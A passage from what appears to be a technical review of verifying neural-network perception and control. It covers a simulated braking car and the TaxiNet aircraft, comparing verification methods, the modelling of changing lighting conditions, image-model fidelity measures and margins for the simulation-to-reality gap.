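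Suppose cars travel at between 20 and 20.3 metres per second, and the controller's braking command rises evenly from 0.4 for the slowest car to 0.9 for the fastest. After one step the slowest car travels at 19.766 and the fastest at 19.931, so the spread of speeds shrinks from 0.3 to 0.165. A program that stores separate ranges for speed and command must also allow for the slowest car braking at 0.9 and the fastest at 0.4. It therefore calculates a range from 19.631 to 20.066, a spread of 0.435. On the next step, this wider range of speeds allows a wider range of commands, so the calculated spread keeps growing even though the controller is bringing the actual speeds closer together.

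Cai and colleagues encountered a more extreme version of this problem. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any of the 10,000 cells in their 100 by 100 grid safe. They covered each computed set with whole cells and started the next step from those cells. One cell contains cars 59.4 to 60 metres from the obstacle that move at no more than 0.3 metres per second. By the equations of motion, such a car would stop within three centimetres. It advances at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that can take it into the neighbouring cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The next step then starts from all of that cell, including its far edge, so the computed set can move one cell closer at every step until it reaches the obstacle.

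To remedy this, they joined several turns of the loop into one large network, a technique called unrolling. The joined network takes as input the starting state and a separate set of latents for each step. Its bounds remain functions of the starting state, so the program still accounts for the fact that the faster car was the one that braked harder. The program also rounds to whole cells less often. They verified 384 cells with two steps joined and 2,669 with three.

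Unrolling takes a lot of computing time. Cai and colleagues analysed one or two steps at a time in the taxiing task, where the aircraft settles near the centreline. The older method left 661 cells as possible final positions, the one-step analysis left 383, and the two-step analysis left 240. Going from one step to two raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

The joined network must also include the equations of motion. The braking equations are linear, so they form an ordinary layer. The taxiing equations contain a tangent, which tends to infinity at 90 degrees. α,β-CROWN's initial estimate of the steering angle was too wide, so it returned infinite bounds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) handles nonlinear motion by enclosing each function between flat surfaces that a verifier can treat like the lines around a ReLU. When the surfaces are too far apart,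 its program divides the region and fits new ones to each part.

### The procedure in order

For the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues combine several analyses and leave the expensive ones for the cells that cheaper ones cannot decide.

The procedure begins by searching each cell for failures. The program simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents per cell, then runs a more targeted search. If a run ends in a collision, the program repeats it in higher-precision arithmetic and, if the collision recurs, marks the whole cell as falsified. Some states in that cell may be safe, but excluding the entire cell keeps the verified region trustworthy. This search takes the least computation of any part of the procedure, and it avoids attempts to prove that falsified cells are safe.

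Forward analysis then bounds the images, commands and states for each remaining cell, one step at a time. It succeeds as soon as the upper bound on the speed reaches zero, and fails if the lower bound on the distance reaches zero first. At this stage the program also tunes the slopes of its linear bounds.

If forward analysis fails on a cell, the program divides it into 4, 16 or 36 smaller cells and counts the original as verified only if it can verify every part. It had to divide three cells into 144 parts each. On the colour version, it also splits on neurons.

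Symbolic analysis comes next. It uses Cai and colleagues' unrolling, modified to run faster, and keeps the links between steps that forward analysis discards.

The last analysis works backwards from the collision to compute a set that contains every state from which the car might still hit the obstacle. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that if this set is inexact, it must be too large rather than too small, because a state it missed might lead to a collision. For a goal such as standing still, the computed set should instead contain only states that are certain to reach the goal.

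*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to combine the two directions. The program divides the run into a forward part and a backward part. The car is safe if no state reachable in the forward part can lead to a collision in the remaining steps.

The braking equations show why this helps. Even with no braking command, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second, so from speed v it stops after about v²/5.06 metres. At 15 metres per second that is 44 metres, so a car 30 metres away must brake to stop in time. Suppose forward analysis shows that, after some braking, the car is still at least 18 metres away and travels at no more than 9 metres per second. From there it needs only about 16 metres to stop without braking. This completes the proof, so the program does not have to track the growing errors until the car stops.

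### Results on the braking benchmark

Both groups ran the car's controller at 20 hertz, or one image and one command every 0.05 seconds. The grey version uses the same GAN in both papers. One GPU-hour is an hour of computing on one graphics processor.

| Image model | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
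| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grey version, the 2026 procedure classified all 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left undecided. One was unsafe and the rest were safe, so almost all of the earlier method's failures were false alarms.

The computing times are harder to compare. Akinwande and colleagues quote 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give that figure for a car controlled at 10 hertz, and the two groups used different hardware. The newer method took less than 10 GPU-hours on the cells that the earlier method had verified and about 1,030 on those it had left open.

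The colour version is unfinished. The procedure had failed on only three of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed the other 1,822. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, assuming the remaining cells are as hard as the last fifth of the grey version, which took 880 of its 1,043 hours.

The number of cells that each analysis verified differs sharply between the two versions:

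| Analysis | Grey GAN | Colour world model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tuning and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 0 |
| Backward | 3,774 | 4,216 |

Symbolic analysis contributes almost nothing, although Cai and colleagues could not verify any cells without unrolling. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why. Much of the earlier gain may have come from rounding to whole grid cells less often, so a method that carries its bounds forward without such rounding would gain less.

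Cai and colleagues also found that a slower controller is easier to verify. It takes fewer control steps, so error has fewer chances to accumulate. When they reduced the frequency from 20 hertz to 10, the number of cells with a simulated collision rose by 1.7%, but the unresolved share of the grid fell from 38.7% to 7.4%. At 5 hertz, 4.4% more cells had a simulated collision than at 20, and only 3.5% of the grid was unresolved. An engineer who chose the design with the most verified cells would therefore pick the slowest controller, although it is the least safe of the three.

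### Cells in which the camera matters

About a third of the grid is falsified in both versions, mostly because the car starts too close to stop in time. At full braking (7.93 m/s²), it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s and 57 metres at 30 m/s. Starting states closer than this make up 31.5% of the grid's area, and no controller could prevent a collision from them, even with perfect perception.

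A cell counts as falsified if a single state in it fails. By the same equations, about 3,300 cells contain at least one state from which full braking comes too late. That leaves at least about 150 falsified cells on the grey version, and about 185 on the colour version, in which a car that braked fully from the start would have stopped in time. The fault in those cells may be in the perception network, or in a controller that brakes too gently or too late even when it is given the correct distance.

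The other end of the grid is just as uninformative, because in about 3,780 cells the car stops in time even if the controller never brakes. The requirement that the car come to a stop is also easy to meet, since a car travelling at 30 metres per second has stopped by step 238, the last step of the run, even without braking.

The image can therefore affect the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. On the grey version, the procedure verified about 2,760 of these, or 95%, which is a strong result. The colour version looks weaker by this measure than in the headline figures. The procedure decided 82% of all its cells, but the unresolved ones are probably all among the 2,900, in which case 63% of the cells where the image matters are unresolved.

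On the grey version, backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, almost exactly the number in which the car needs no braking. The match could be a coincidence, but if these are the same cells, backward analysis confirmed only what the equations of motion already guarantee. Cai and colleagues' result at 20 hertz would then not depend on perception either, because all 2,669 cells they verified are among those 3,774. On the colour version, backward analysis verified over 400 more cells than the number in which the car needs no braking, so it must have used the controller's behaviour. The same is true of Cai and colleagues' analysis at 10 hertz, which verified 5,739 cells.

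### Attention layers

The colour result uses a perception network built from convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed weights. The network that Cai and colleagues released for colour images also contains attention layers, which compute their weights from the image. Most current language models and many vision systems use transformers, which consist largely of attention layers.

An attention layer compares parts of the image with one another, uses a function called softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average a set of values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that softmax and products of unknowns make these layers difficult to verify. Suppose two weights each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and both values are 1. The average is exactly 1, because the weights add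 up to 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores this constraint and allows any result from 0.6 to 1.4.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) partly addresses this by computing the exact worst case of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own range. It still treats the scores as independent, and according to the paper, tighter bounds would have to use the relations between them.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the cost on a block of 100 cells, starting 10.8 to 16.8 metres from the obstacle at 8.7 to 11.7 metres per second. Each perception network had a budget of 10 GPU-hours, and the program moved on to other cells if it finished the block:

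| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, as released | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

Among the small networks, attention roughly halves the number of verified cells and leaves accuracy unchanged. The large network is more than twice as accurate, but it yields one-twelfth as many verified cells as the convolutional network. An engineer who needs a proof within a fixed budget may have to accept less accurate perception.

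Cai and colleagues verified a controller with attention layers at 10 hertz, using a GAN as the image model. They proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% unresolved. The computation took about 3,600 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as long as for the convolutional controller.

### Larger images and more conditions

All the braking results are for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels records about 2,000 times as many. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, tested images of up to 100 by 100 pixels on three simple control tasks. Their image model treats each moving object as a cut-out that shifts or rotates with the state, and uses that motion to bound every pixel without a trained generator. For a two-part swinging arm, bounding one set of images took 5 seconds at 25 by 25 pixels and 26 seconds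 at 100 by 100.

The gap between the computed bounds and simulated states also grew with the number of steps, and it tended to be wider for larger images. Estornell and colleagues caution that each image size had its own controller, so the gap may have been wider because the controllers trained on large images behaved less predictably.

Adding conditions beyond the colour version's single sun height would also require more computation. Cai and colleagues expect that more latents, wider ranges, sharper images and additional state variables will require better methods. Extra state variables add an especially large amount of computation because each one multiplies the number of grid cells. A third variable, such as the car's sideways position, would turn 10,000 cells into a million at the same resolution.

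### Rounding and software errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format common on graphics processors, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that a verifier that doesn't account for such errors can report a false claim as proven.

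Even if a verifier rounds carefully, its bounds may not hold for the network running in the car, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Such verifiers bound the network as a mathematical function, but the car runs a rounded version of it. The rounding depends on the order of additions, which can differ between processors and even between runs.

Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and use 64-bit arithmetic only for the final check of whether a distance or speed has reached zero. They compare the two formats for discrepancies, which may reveal errors but does not rule them out. For the braking car, a practical precaution would be to count a cell as verified only if the car stops with, say, ten centimetres to spare. This margin would allow for small rounding errors, but nobody can prove it is wide enough without a bound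 on those errors.

Verification software can also have bugs. Brix and colleagues report that, on a benchmark with attention layers, the competition version of Marabou could declare properties proven when counterexamples should have existed. The team traced the problem to a commercial optimisation program Marabou relied on. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Running a second, independent verifier on the same cells would catch some of these errors but double the computation.

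### Two kinds of pessimism

Estornell and colleagues warn that worst-case verification is "often inherently conservative" and may restrict a system that behaves well almost all the time. The braking results help separate two reasons for this conservatism.

One reason a proof can fail for a safe cell is that the bounds are too loose. Cai and colleagues could not verify 3,867 safe cells for this reason, but better methods and more computing time removed the problem.

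The other reason is that the claim covers every point in the set, so a single sun height at which the car is unsafe refutes it. More computing doesn't change that. Because the latents can change at every step, the car in the colour version has to be safe even if the sun is at 5 degrees in one image and at 80 degrees in the next, 0.05 seconds later.

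## Conditions that change during operation

The sun climbs at most 15 degrees an hour, so its height changes by no more than 0.05 degrees during the 11.9 seconds of a braking run. A claim that allows the sun to jump from the horizon to overhead between two images therefore covers many runs that cannot happen. An engineer can exclude these runs by stating both which values a condition may take and how it may change during a run.

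### Fixed, rate-limited and free conditions

Three versions of the safety claim differ only in the sequences of conditions they allow. In all three, every ξ(t) lies in Ξ.

Fixed: ξ(t+1) = ξ(t)

Rate-limited: |ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)| ≤ r

Free: no further restriction

Conditions that stay fixed also satisfy any limit on how fast conditions may change, and conditions that change within such a limit are a special case of conditions that change freely. A worst-case proof that a car is safe under freely changing conditions therefore also proves that it is safe in the other two cases. The reverse does not hold, because a car that is safe under every fixed condition may be unsafe when conditions change.

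Suppose the braking car is 40 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 15 metres per second. Under a low sun, the perception network overestimates the distance until the car is 20 metres away, so the controller does not brake before then. The car reaches that point at 11 metres per second, brakes fully and stops within another 8 metres. Under a high sun, the network overestimates the distance only within the last 20 metres, so the car brakes fully from the start and stops after 14 metres. But if the sun jumps from low to high when the car is 20 metres away, the controller never brakes and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 5 metres per second. The guarantee that the car stops in time therefore holds from this starting state if the sun's height stays fixed, but fails if the height can change during the run.

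*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for programs that compute reachable states. It separates inputs that are known exactly, uncertain but constant, or uncertain and varying over time. One test problem is a line of three vehicles that may lose radio contact. The programs had to prove that a variable for the spacing between vehicles never falls below a limit. The tightest limit they proved was −30 metres when contact fails at known times, and −42 metres when it can fail at any time.

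Letting conditions vary freely during operation can change whether a guarantee holds, as well as how hard it is to prove. JuliaReach's worked example *International Space Station* models one of the station's modules with three uncertain inputs. If the inputs are constant, one output stays within ±0.0005. If they can vary, the output may leave that range, but it provably stays within ±0.0007. The likely reason is that a structure swings furthest when the pushes match its natural frequency, which a constant push cannot do.

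The right claim depends on the condition. For the sun's height, the fixed claim is almost exact. Fog needs a limit on how fast visibility can change per step, and that limit depends on the car's speed. If visibility falls from 2,000 to 100 metres over 50 metres of road, a car at 20 metres per second crosses that stretch in 50 steps, so visibility falls by an average of 38 metres per step. When a car drives under a bridge, the light on the road ahead can change from one image to the next, so free variation is realistic in that case.

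Akinwande and colleagues keep the sun's height fixed within each training run but let it change freely in verification. Their proofs still hold, because the world model computes each image from the current state and sun height alone. However, jumps in the sun's height may be the only reason they could not prove some cells safe, both among the unresolved cells and among the roughly 185 falsified colour cells in which full braking would have stopped the car in time. They did not separately check the claim for a fixed sun height.

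### The condition as an extra state variable

To prove the fixed claim, an engineer can add the condition to the state. The braking car's state then has three numbers, distance, speed and sun height e, and the third equation of motion is

e′ = e

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) call such a quantity a virtual state. If a condition can change by at most r per step, a range from e − r to e + r replaces the equation for e′.

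The extra variable can greatly increase the computation needed, because it multiplies the number of grid cells. If an engineer divides the sun's 90-degree range of height into 18 slices of 5 degrees, the 10,000 cells of the braking task become 180,000. At the estimated 3,600 GPU-hours for one colour grid, 18 such grids would take about 65,000 GPU-hours, or more than seven years on one GPU. This estimate is probably too high, because narrower ranges of sun height give tighter bounds and leave fewer cells for the expensive analyses.

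Slicing lets the engineer use existing software, run once per slice, because the verifier can still allow any movement of the sun within a slice. If the engineer widens each slice by 0.05 degrees, every real run stays inside a single slice, so the proofs together cover the sun's real movement.

For systems with linear equations, extra variables add little computation. JuliaReach handles the constant inputs of the space station model by adding three variables to the existing 270. Althoff and colleagues report that a constant load took less time to analyse than a varying one in a 2,000-variable test problem about a vibrating beam. One program took 37 seconds for the constant load and 68 seconds for the varying one, and another took 4 seconds and 869 seconds respectively.

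Another way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate the set of safe states for each value of the condition. Borquez and colleagues do this. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a car near the limit of its tyres' grip. Its model keeps the road's friction fixed over a 12-second horizon, but lets an opponent disturb the car's rotation and sideways motion at every step. The network gives a separate safe set for each friction value, so the car does not have to drive as cautiously on dry tarmac as on ice. A filter based on this network kept a full-size car within its boundaries in every test session. But the network only approximates the safe sets, and Sahin and colleagues describe the result as uncertified.

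Safety under each fixed condition does not guarantee safety when the condition changes. Borquez and colleagues simulated a vehicle that flees from a pursuer and suddenly loses half its ability to turn. Its position, safe until then, immediately became unsafe. A controller that accounted for the failure avoided a collision, but only narrowly and with the help of a later repair. A controller that kept using the old safe set collided. A car would face the same problem if it entered a fog bank at a speed that is safe only in clear air.

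### Errors that persist

A worst-case analysis that lets conditions vary freely is too pessimistic for sunlight. A probabilistic analysis that draws new conditions at every step can be too optimistic, because random errors partly cancel.

Suppose a perception error pushes an aircraft sideways by up to 0.1 metres per step for 20 steps, and nothing corrects the drift. If the error stays at its maximum, the aircraft ends up 2 metres off course. Now suppose that each step's error is an independent draw, with every value between −0.1 and 0.1 equally likely. The standard deviation of one draw is 0.1/√3, or 0.058 metres, and the standard deviation of the total is

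√20 · 0.058 ≈ 0.26 metres

The total effect of a persistent error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the sum of independent errors typically grows with the square root of that number. The difference is larger still for rare events. If the analyst draws the error once and keeps it for all 20 steps, the aircraft drifts more than 1 metre in half of all runs. With a new draw at every step, it drifts that far in fewer than one run in 10,000. Both cases have the same distribution of errors in a single image, so testing images separately cannot distinguish them.

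Random searches for failures have the same weakness. If a program draws a new sun height at every step, the chance that 20 draws in a row all fall in the lowest tenth of the range is 1 in 10²⁰. The search will almost never test a steady low sun, which is normal on a winter afternoon.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the persistence of detection failures in a driving simulator. A car approached a slower vehicle and followed it to a red light, while its perception system sometimes failed to detect the vehicle. They varied the share of time in which the system detected the vehicle and the average length of the gaps in detection. Collisions became rarer as the share rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could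 avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle only a small part of the time.

Brief, frequent failures can be at least as dangerous as long gaps. In another scenario, the system detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every image but often failed to recognise that it was the same person as before, so it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of this failure approached one half in each image, the car did not brake. *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for perception in automated driving, gives a similar example in which repeated errors about an oncoming car's position lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn. Its method uses a formula to link the rate of errors in single images to the rate of dangerous sequences. The formula can differ for each condition, because consecutive errors may be more common in fog than at noon.

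### TaxiNet in bright and dark light

TaxiNet, an experimental perception network from Boeing, uses a picture of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the most pessimistic assumption possible, that the network's estimate could be anything at every step. Such an analysis can show which estimates need to be right for the aircraft to stay safe, but it cannot give the probability of an error when some are wrong.

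Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate that probability and keep the lighting constant for many steps at a time. They divide the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees enters a further error state and stays there.

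They also divide the recorded images into a bright set and a dark set. TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91.25% accurate on the bright images and 53.87% accurate on the dark ones. Many of the errors on dark images were in the same direction. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 499 dark images correctly, but classified 621 others as showing the aircraft centred and turned to the same side. The corresponding numbers for bright images were 964 and 44.

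For each lighting condition, Watson and colleagues count how often TaxiNet gives each estimate in each state. The controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion determine what happens after each estimate, so the counts yield the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. If the matrix P holds the bright probabilities and Q the dark ones, then 20 bright steps followed by 20 dark steps give

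P²⁰ · Q²⁰

These are the probabilities that the aircraft reaches the error state within 40 steps:

| Lighting | Centred and straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

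The columns describe how the aircraft starts. In the first, which Watson and colleagues call nominal, it is centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise starts wherever an error is most likely. Darkness is worse when it comes first than when it follows bright light, probably because a bright start gives the controller time to centre the aircraft.

### What the pooled figure hides

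The pooled row uses a single Markov chain for all the images, bright and dark. This amounts to redrawing the lighting at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. The resulting 0.307 for a nominal start therefore applies to an aircraft on a taxiway where the light switches randomly between bright and dark. If half the images are dark, the chance of 40 dark steps in a row is about one in a trillion, so the pooled model almost never includes an aircraft taxiing at night.

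The pooled error probability of 0.307 is not far off as an average. If half of all runs were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, the average would be 0.29, and if two-thirds were dark it would be 0.38. Independent draws distort the result less here than in the drifting aircraft example, perhaps because the controller keeps correcting the position. But an error is 18 times as likely in the dark (0.551) as in bright light (0.030). An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not know that limiting the system to bright conditions removes most of the danger.

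Even with a separate model for each lighting condition, the Markov chain draws a new perception error independently at every step. Successive images from a slowly moving aircraft look nearly alike, so a network that makes an error on one will often make an error on the next. If a patch of dark tarmac causes TaxiNet to make errors for 20 steps in a row, the model computes the probability of this as if the errors were independent, which makes it very low. The true probability of leaving the taxiway may therefore be higher than the one in the table.

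### Lighting in an unknown order

An engineer rarely knows in what order bright and dark stretches will come. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that covers every order. It requires a set φ of probability distributions over the aircraft's starting state, with two properties. From any distribution in φ, the probability of an error during a stretch of 20 steps is at most ε, whether the stretch is bright or dark. And if no error occurs, the distribution at the end of the stretch is again in φ. The probability of an error within k stretches is then at most

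1 − (1 − ε)^k

The rule doesn't assume that stretches are independent, although its formula resembles the one for independent events. The bound ε holds for every distribution in φ, so it still applies after any earlier stretch without an error.

To find φ, the program picks a value of ε and takes all starting distributions that meet the limit for both bright and dark stretches. A solver then checks whether an aircraft that avoids an error always ends up in φ again. If it does not, the program tries a larger ε. For bright stretches alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the bound is 9.6% after ten stretches. For bright and dark in any order, Watson and colleagues use ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% after two stretches, 84% after five and 97% after ten. (The 0.551 in the table is higher than 52% because a nominal start allows some distributions outside φ.)

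This rule combines two of the earlier claims, since the lighting is fixed within a stretch but can change between stretches. A laptop prepared the two lighting models in about 80 seconds and could then combine them in any order almost at once. The method needs no image model and works for a network of any size, because it uses only the network's estimates on recorded images. The accuracy of its probabilities is therefore limited by the quality of those recordings.

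Watson and colleagues assume that an expert can list a finite number of conditions and supply representative images for each, taken in every state. They also assume that the probabilities of TaxiNet's estimates depend only on the lighting condition and the band the aircraft is in. Each sideways band is 3.2 metres wide, so images taken at its opposite edges may be quite different. Because the models are simplified, Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt". They leave gradual changes in conditions to future work, so the rule gives no bound for an aircraft that taxis while the light fades at dusk.

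## How far the image model departs from the camera

A proof about the braking car carries over from the image model g to the real camera if, for every state s that the car reaches and every condition ξ in Ξ,

h(s, ξ) ∈ g(s, Z)

where g(s, Z) is the set of all images that g produces in state s as z runs over Z. The reason is a step-by-step argument. The car starts in a state that the proof covers. If g can also produce its camera image, the verifier has already allowed for the resulting braking command, so the next state lies in the computed set. The same reasoning applies to that state, and so on to the end of the run.

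Almost no image model meets this condition exactly. For example, the colour world model that Akinwande and colleagues trained has one latent variable, the sun's height. In a given state, its images therefore form a single curve in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a little sensor noise in one pixel moves a camera image off that curve.

A weaker condition is enough, because the controller receives only the true speed and an estimate of the distance. Let p stand for the perception network. The proof still carries over if, for every state reached and every ξ in Ξ, some z in Z gives

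| p(h(s, ξ)) − p(g(s, z)) | ≤ e

and the verifier has widened every range of distance estimates by e on both sides. Suppose that g's images of an obstacle 30 metres away lead to estimates between 29.7 and 30.4 metres. With e = 0.8, the verifier has to allow for estimates from 28.9 to 31.2. This takes little extra computation, but it widens the range of possible braking commands, so some cells lose their proofs.

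Small errors can matter. Suppose a controller brakes fully once its estimate of the distance to an obstacle falls below 28 metres. At 20 metres per second the car needs about 25 metres to stop, and it may travel another metre before the next image arrives. If the perception network overestimates the distance by two metres, the car can hit the obstacle.

Akinwande and colleagues' proofs include no such margin. Instead, they report how closely their model's images resemble camera images.

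### Two measures of similarity

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference in brightness between corresponding pixels in two images. When brightness is measured from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.12 corresponds to a typical difference of about 30 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns of light and dark. For a small window of the image, it is

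SSIM = (2·m₁·m₂ + 0.0001) · (2·c + 0.0009) / ((m₁² + m₂² + 0.0001) · (v₁ + v₂ + 0.0009))

where m₁ and m₂ are the window's average brightness in the two images, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and c is the covariance. Identical windows score 1. If the light and dark patches do not line up, c is near 0 and so is the score. Akinwande and colleagues used windows of 7 by 7 pixels and averaged the scores.

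They gave each image model the states recorded with a set of test images, and compared its output with those images:

| Task | Image model | Parameters | RMSE (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Smaller network imitating a GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
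| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models do better on both tasks. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the braking GANs reproduce the average brightness of the scene but not its structure.

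The comparison somewhat favours the colour world model, which was given the sun's height for each test image. The GAN had no information about the light and ran with its noise latents at the middle of their range. Cai and colleagues have not published their GANs' training images, so differences in training data may also explain part of the gap. On the taxiing task, the smaller network did worse than the world models even though the GAN it imitates had trained on the test images.

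The complete result on the grey braking task depends on the model with the lowest SSIM in the table, the GAN that scores 0.449.

### What a good average can hide

Neither measure takes account of which pixels the controller depends on. Suppose a distant obstacle covers 2 by 2 pixels near the middle of a 32 by 32 grey image and is darker than a plain background by 0.5. An image model that leaves out the obstacle and reproduces everything else perfectly has an RMSE of

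0.5 · √(4/1,024) ≈ 0.031

Only 64 of the image's 676 windows contain any part of the obstacle, so the average SSIM is 0.905 even if all 64 score 0. This model shows an empty road, yet it scores better on both RMSE and SSIM than every model in the table. Conversely, a model that makes the whole scene slightly too bright can have a poor RMSE without affecting the distance estimate.

Averaging over many images hides errors in the same way. The colour world model's RMSE of 0.1181 could come from similar errors on all test images, or from an RMSE of 0.10 on 98% of them and 0.46 on the other 2%, which might be the ones with a low sun. The transfer condition has to hold at every sun height, including low ones.

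Akinwande and colleagues also plotted the distances that the perception network estimates from each model's images. These estimates are closer to what the controller uses. The plots show their median and middle half, but the largest errors, which the margin e has to cover, lie outside that range.

Geng and colleagues compared their deterministic world model with a GAN on three measures: error in the image, error in the controller's action, and path error, which is the whole system's departure from its true path. Across four tasks, the world model's mean squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, its action error 1.6 to 16.9 times lower, and its path error 1.2 to 50 times lower. On at least one task, the image error was at least 3.2 times lower but the path error was only 1.2 times lower. Path error is the better measure for an engineer who wants to know whether the car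 will stop, but even a small error on the tested paths does not bound the error on others.

### From the simulator to the road

The test images for the braking task come from the CARLA driving simulator, and those for taxiing come from the flight simulator X-Plane. The figures in the table therefore measure how far the image model departs from a simulated camera. A proof about a real car must also account for the difference between the simulated camera and a real one. If the first difference changes the distance estimate by at most 0.8 metres and the second by at most 1.5, the margin e has to be 2.3 metres. Akinwande and colleagues measured only the first difference, and they reported averages rather than upper bounds.

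In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) call the difference between a simulated and a real environment the reality gap, and the resulting difference in a robot's performance the performance gap. They point out that a robot can perform well despite a reality gap if its controller tolerates the differences. The margin e is based on the same idea. But they define both gaps with averages, so a small gap does not establish the transfer condition.

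Simulated bad weather can make perception fail. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used CARLA to simulate a car following another vehicle on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers. With exact measurements from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. When it relied on two widely used perception networks, it was safe in the nine combinations with clear skies but hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in all 45 with fog or rain. The researchers deliberately chose difficult weather, so these figures do not measure how often perception fails in fog. They did not drive a real car through comparable fog, so the experiment also cannot show whether CARLA's fog is easier or harder for perception than real fog.

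People who test automated vehicles doubt that simulators are accurate enough for this purpose. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. Two said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour, among other effects, are expensive or difficult to reproduce faithfully. Participants judged a simulator by what it was used for, since one that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing perception. Some mentioned Gaussian splatting as an improvement, but said that it still has problems with materials and reflections.

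One participant also said that engineers often compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer, and that the compressed version may behave differently from the original. A proof about the original would then concern a network that the car does not use.

These are opinions from a small group, seven of whom the researchers recruited through existing contacts, and they do not measure how large the errors are. But the participants test these systems for a living, and they reported no established way to decide when simulated scenarios are realistic enough.

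### A margin estimated from recorded runs

One remedy is to measure the difference between camera and model and allow for it in the proof with a margin. It is more practical to apply this margin to the perception network's output than to the image. A margin on the image would have to cover the largest difference in any pixel, which is at least as large as the RMSE, so for the colour world model it would be at least 0.118 per pixel. This is unlikely to work, because the runway network described earlier provably tolerated noise of 0.1 on only 1% of its pictures.

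Conformal prediction chooses such a margin by ranking recorded values, much as Christensen and colleagues set the threshold for their region of recorded conditions. Suppose an engineer records 99 real approaches to an obstacle, with a laser measuring the true distance. For each approach, the engineer notes the largest difference between the distance estimates from the camera's images and from the model's images of the same states. The 95th smallest of these 99 differences becomes e. On a new approach, the difference then stays within e at every step with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for N runs and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the difference with rank

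⌈(N + 1) · (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

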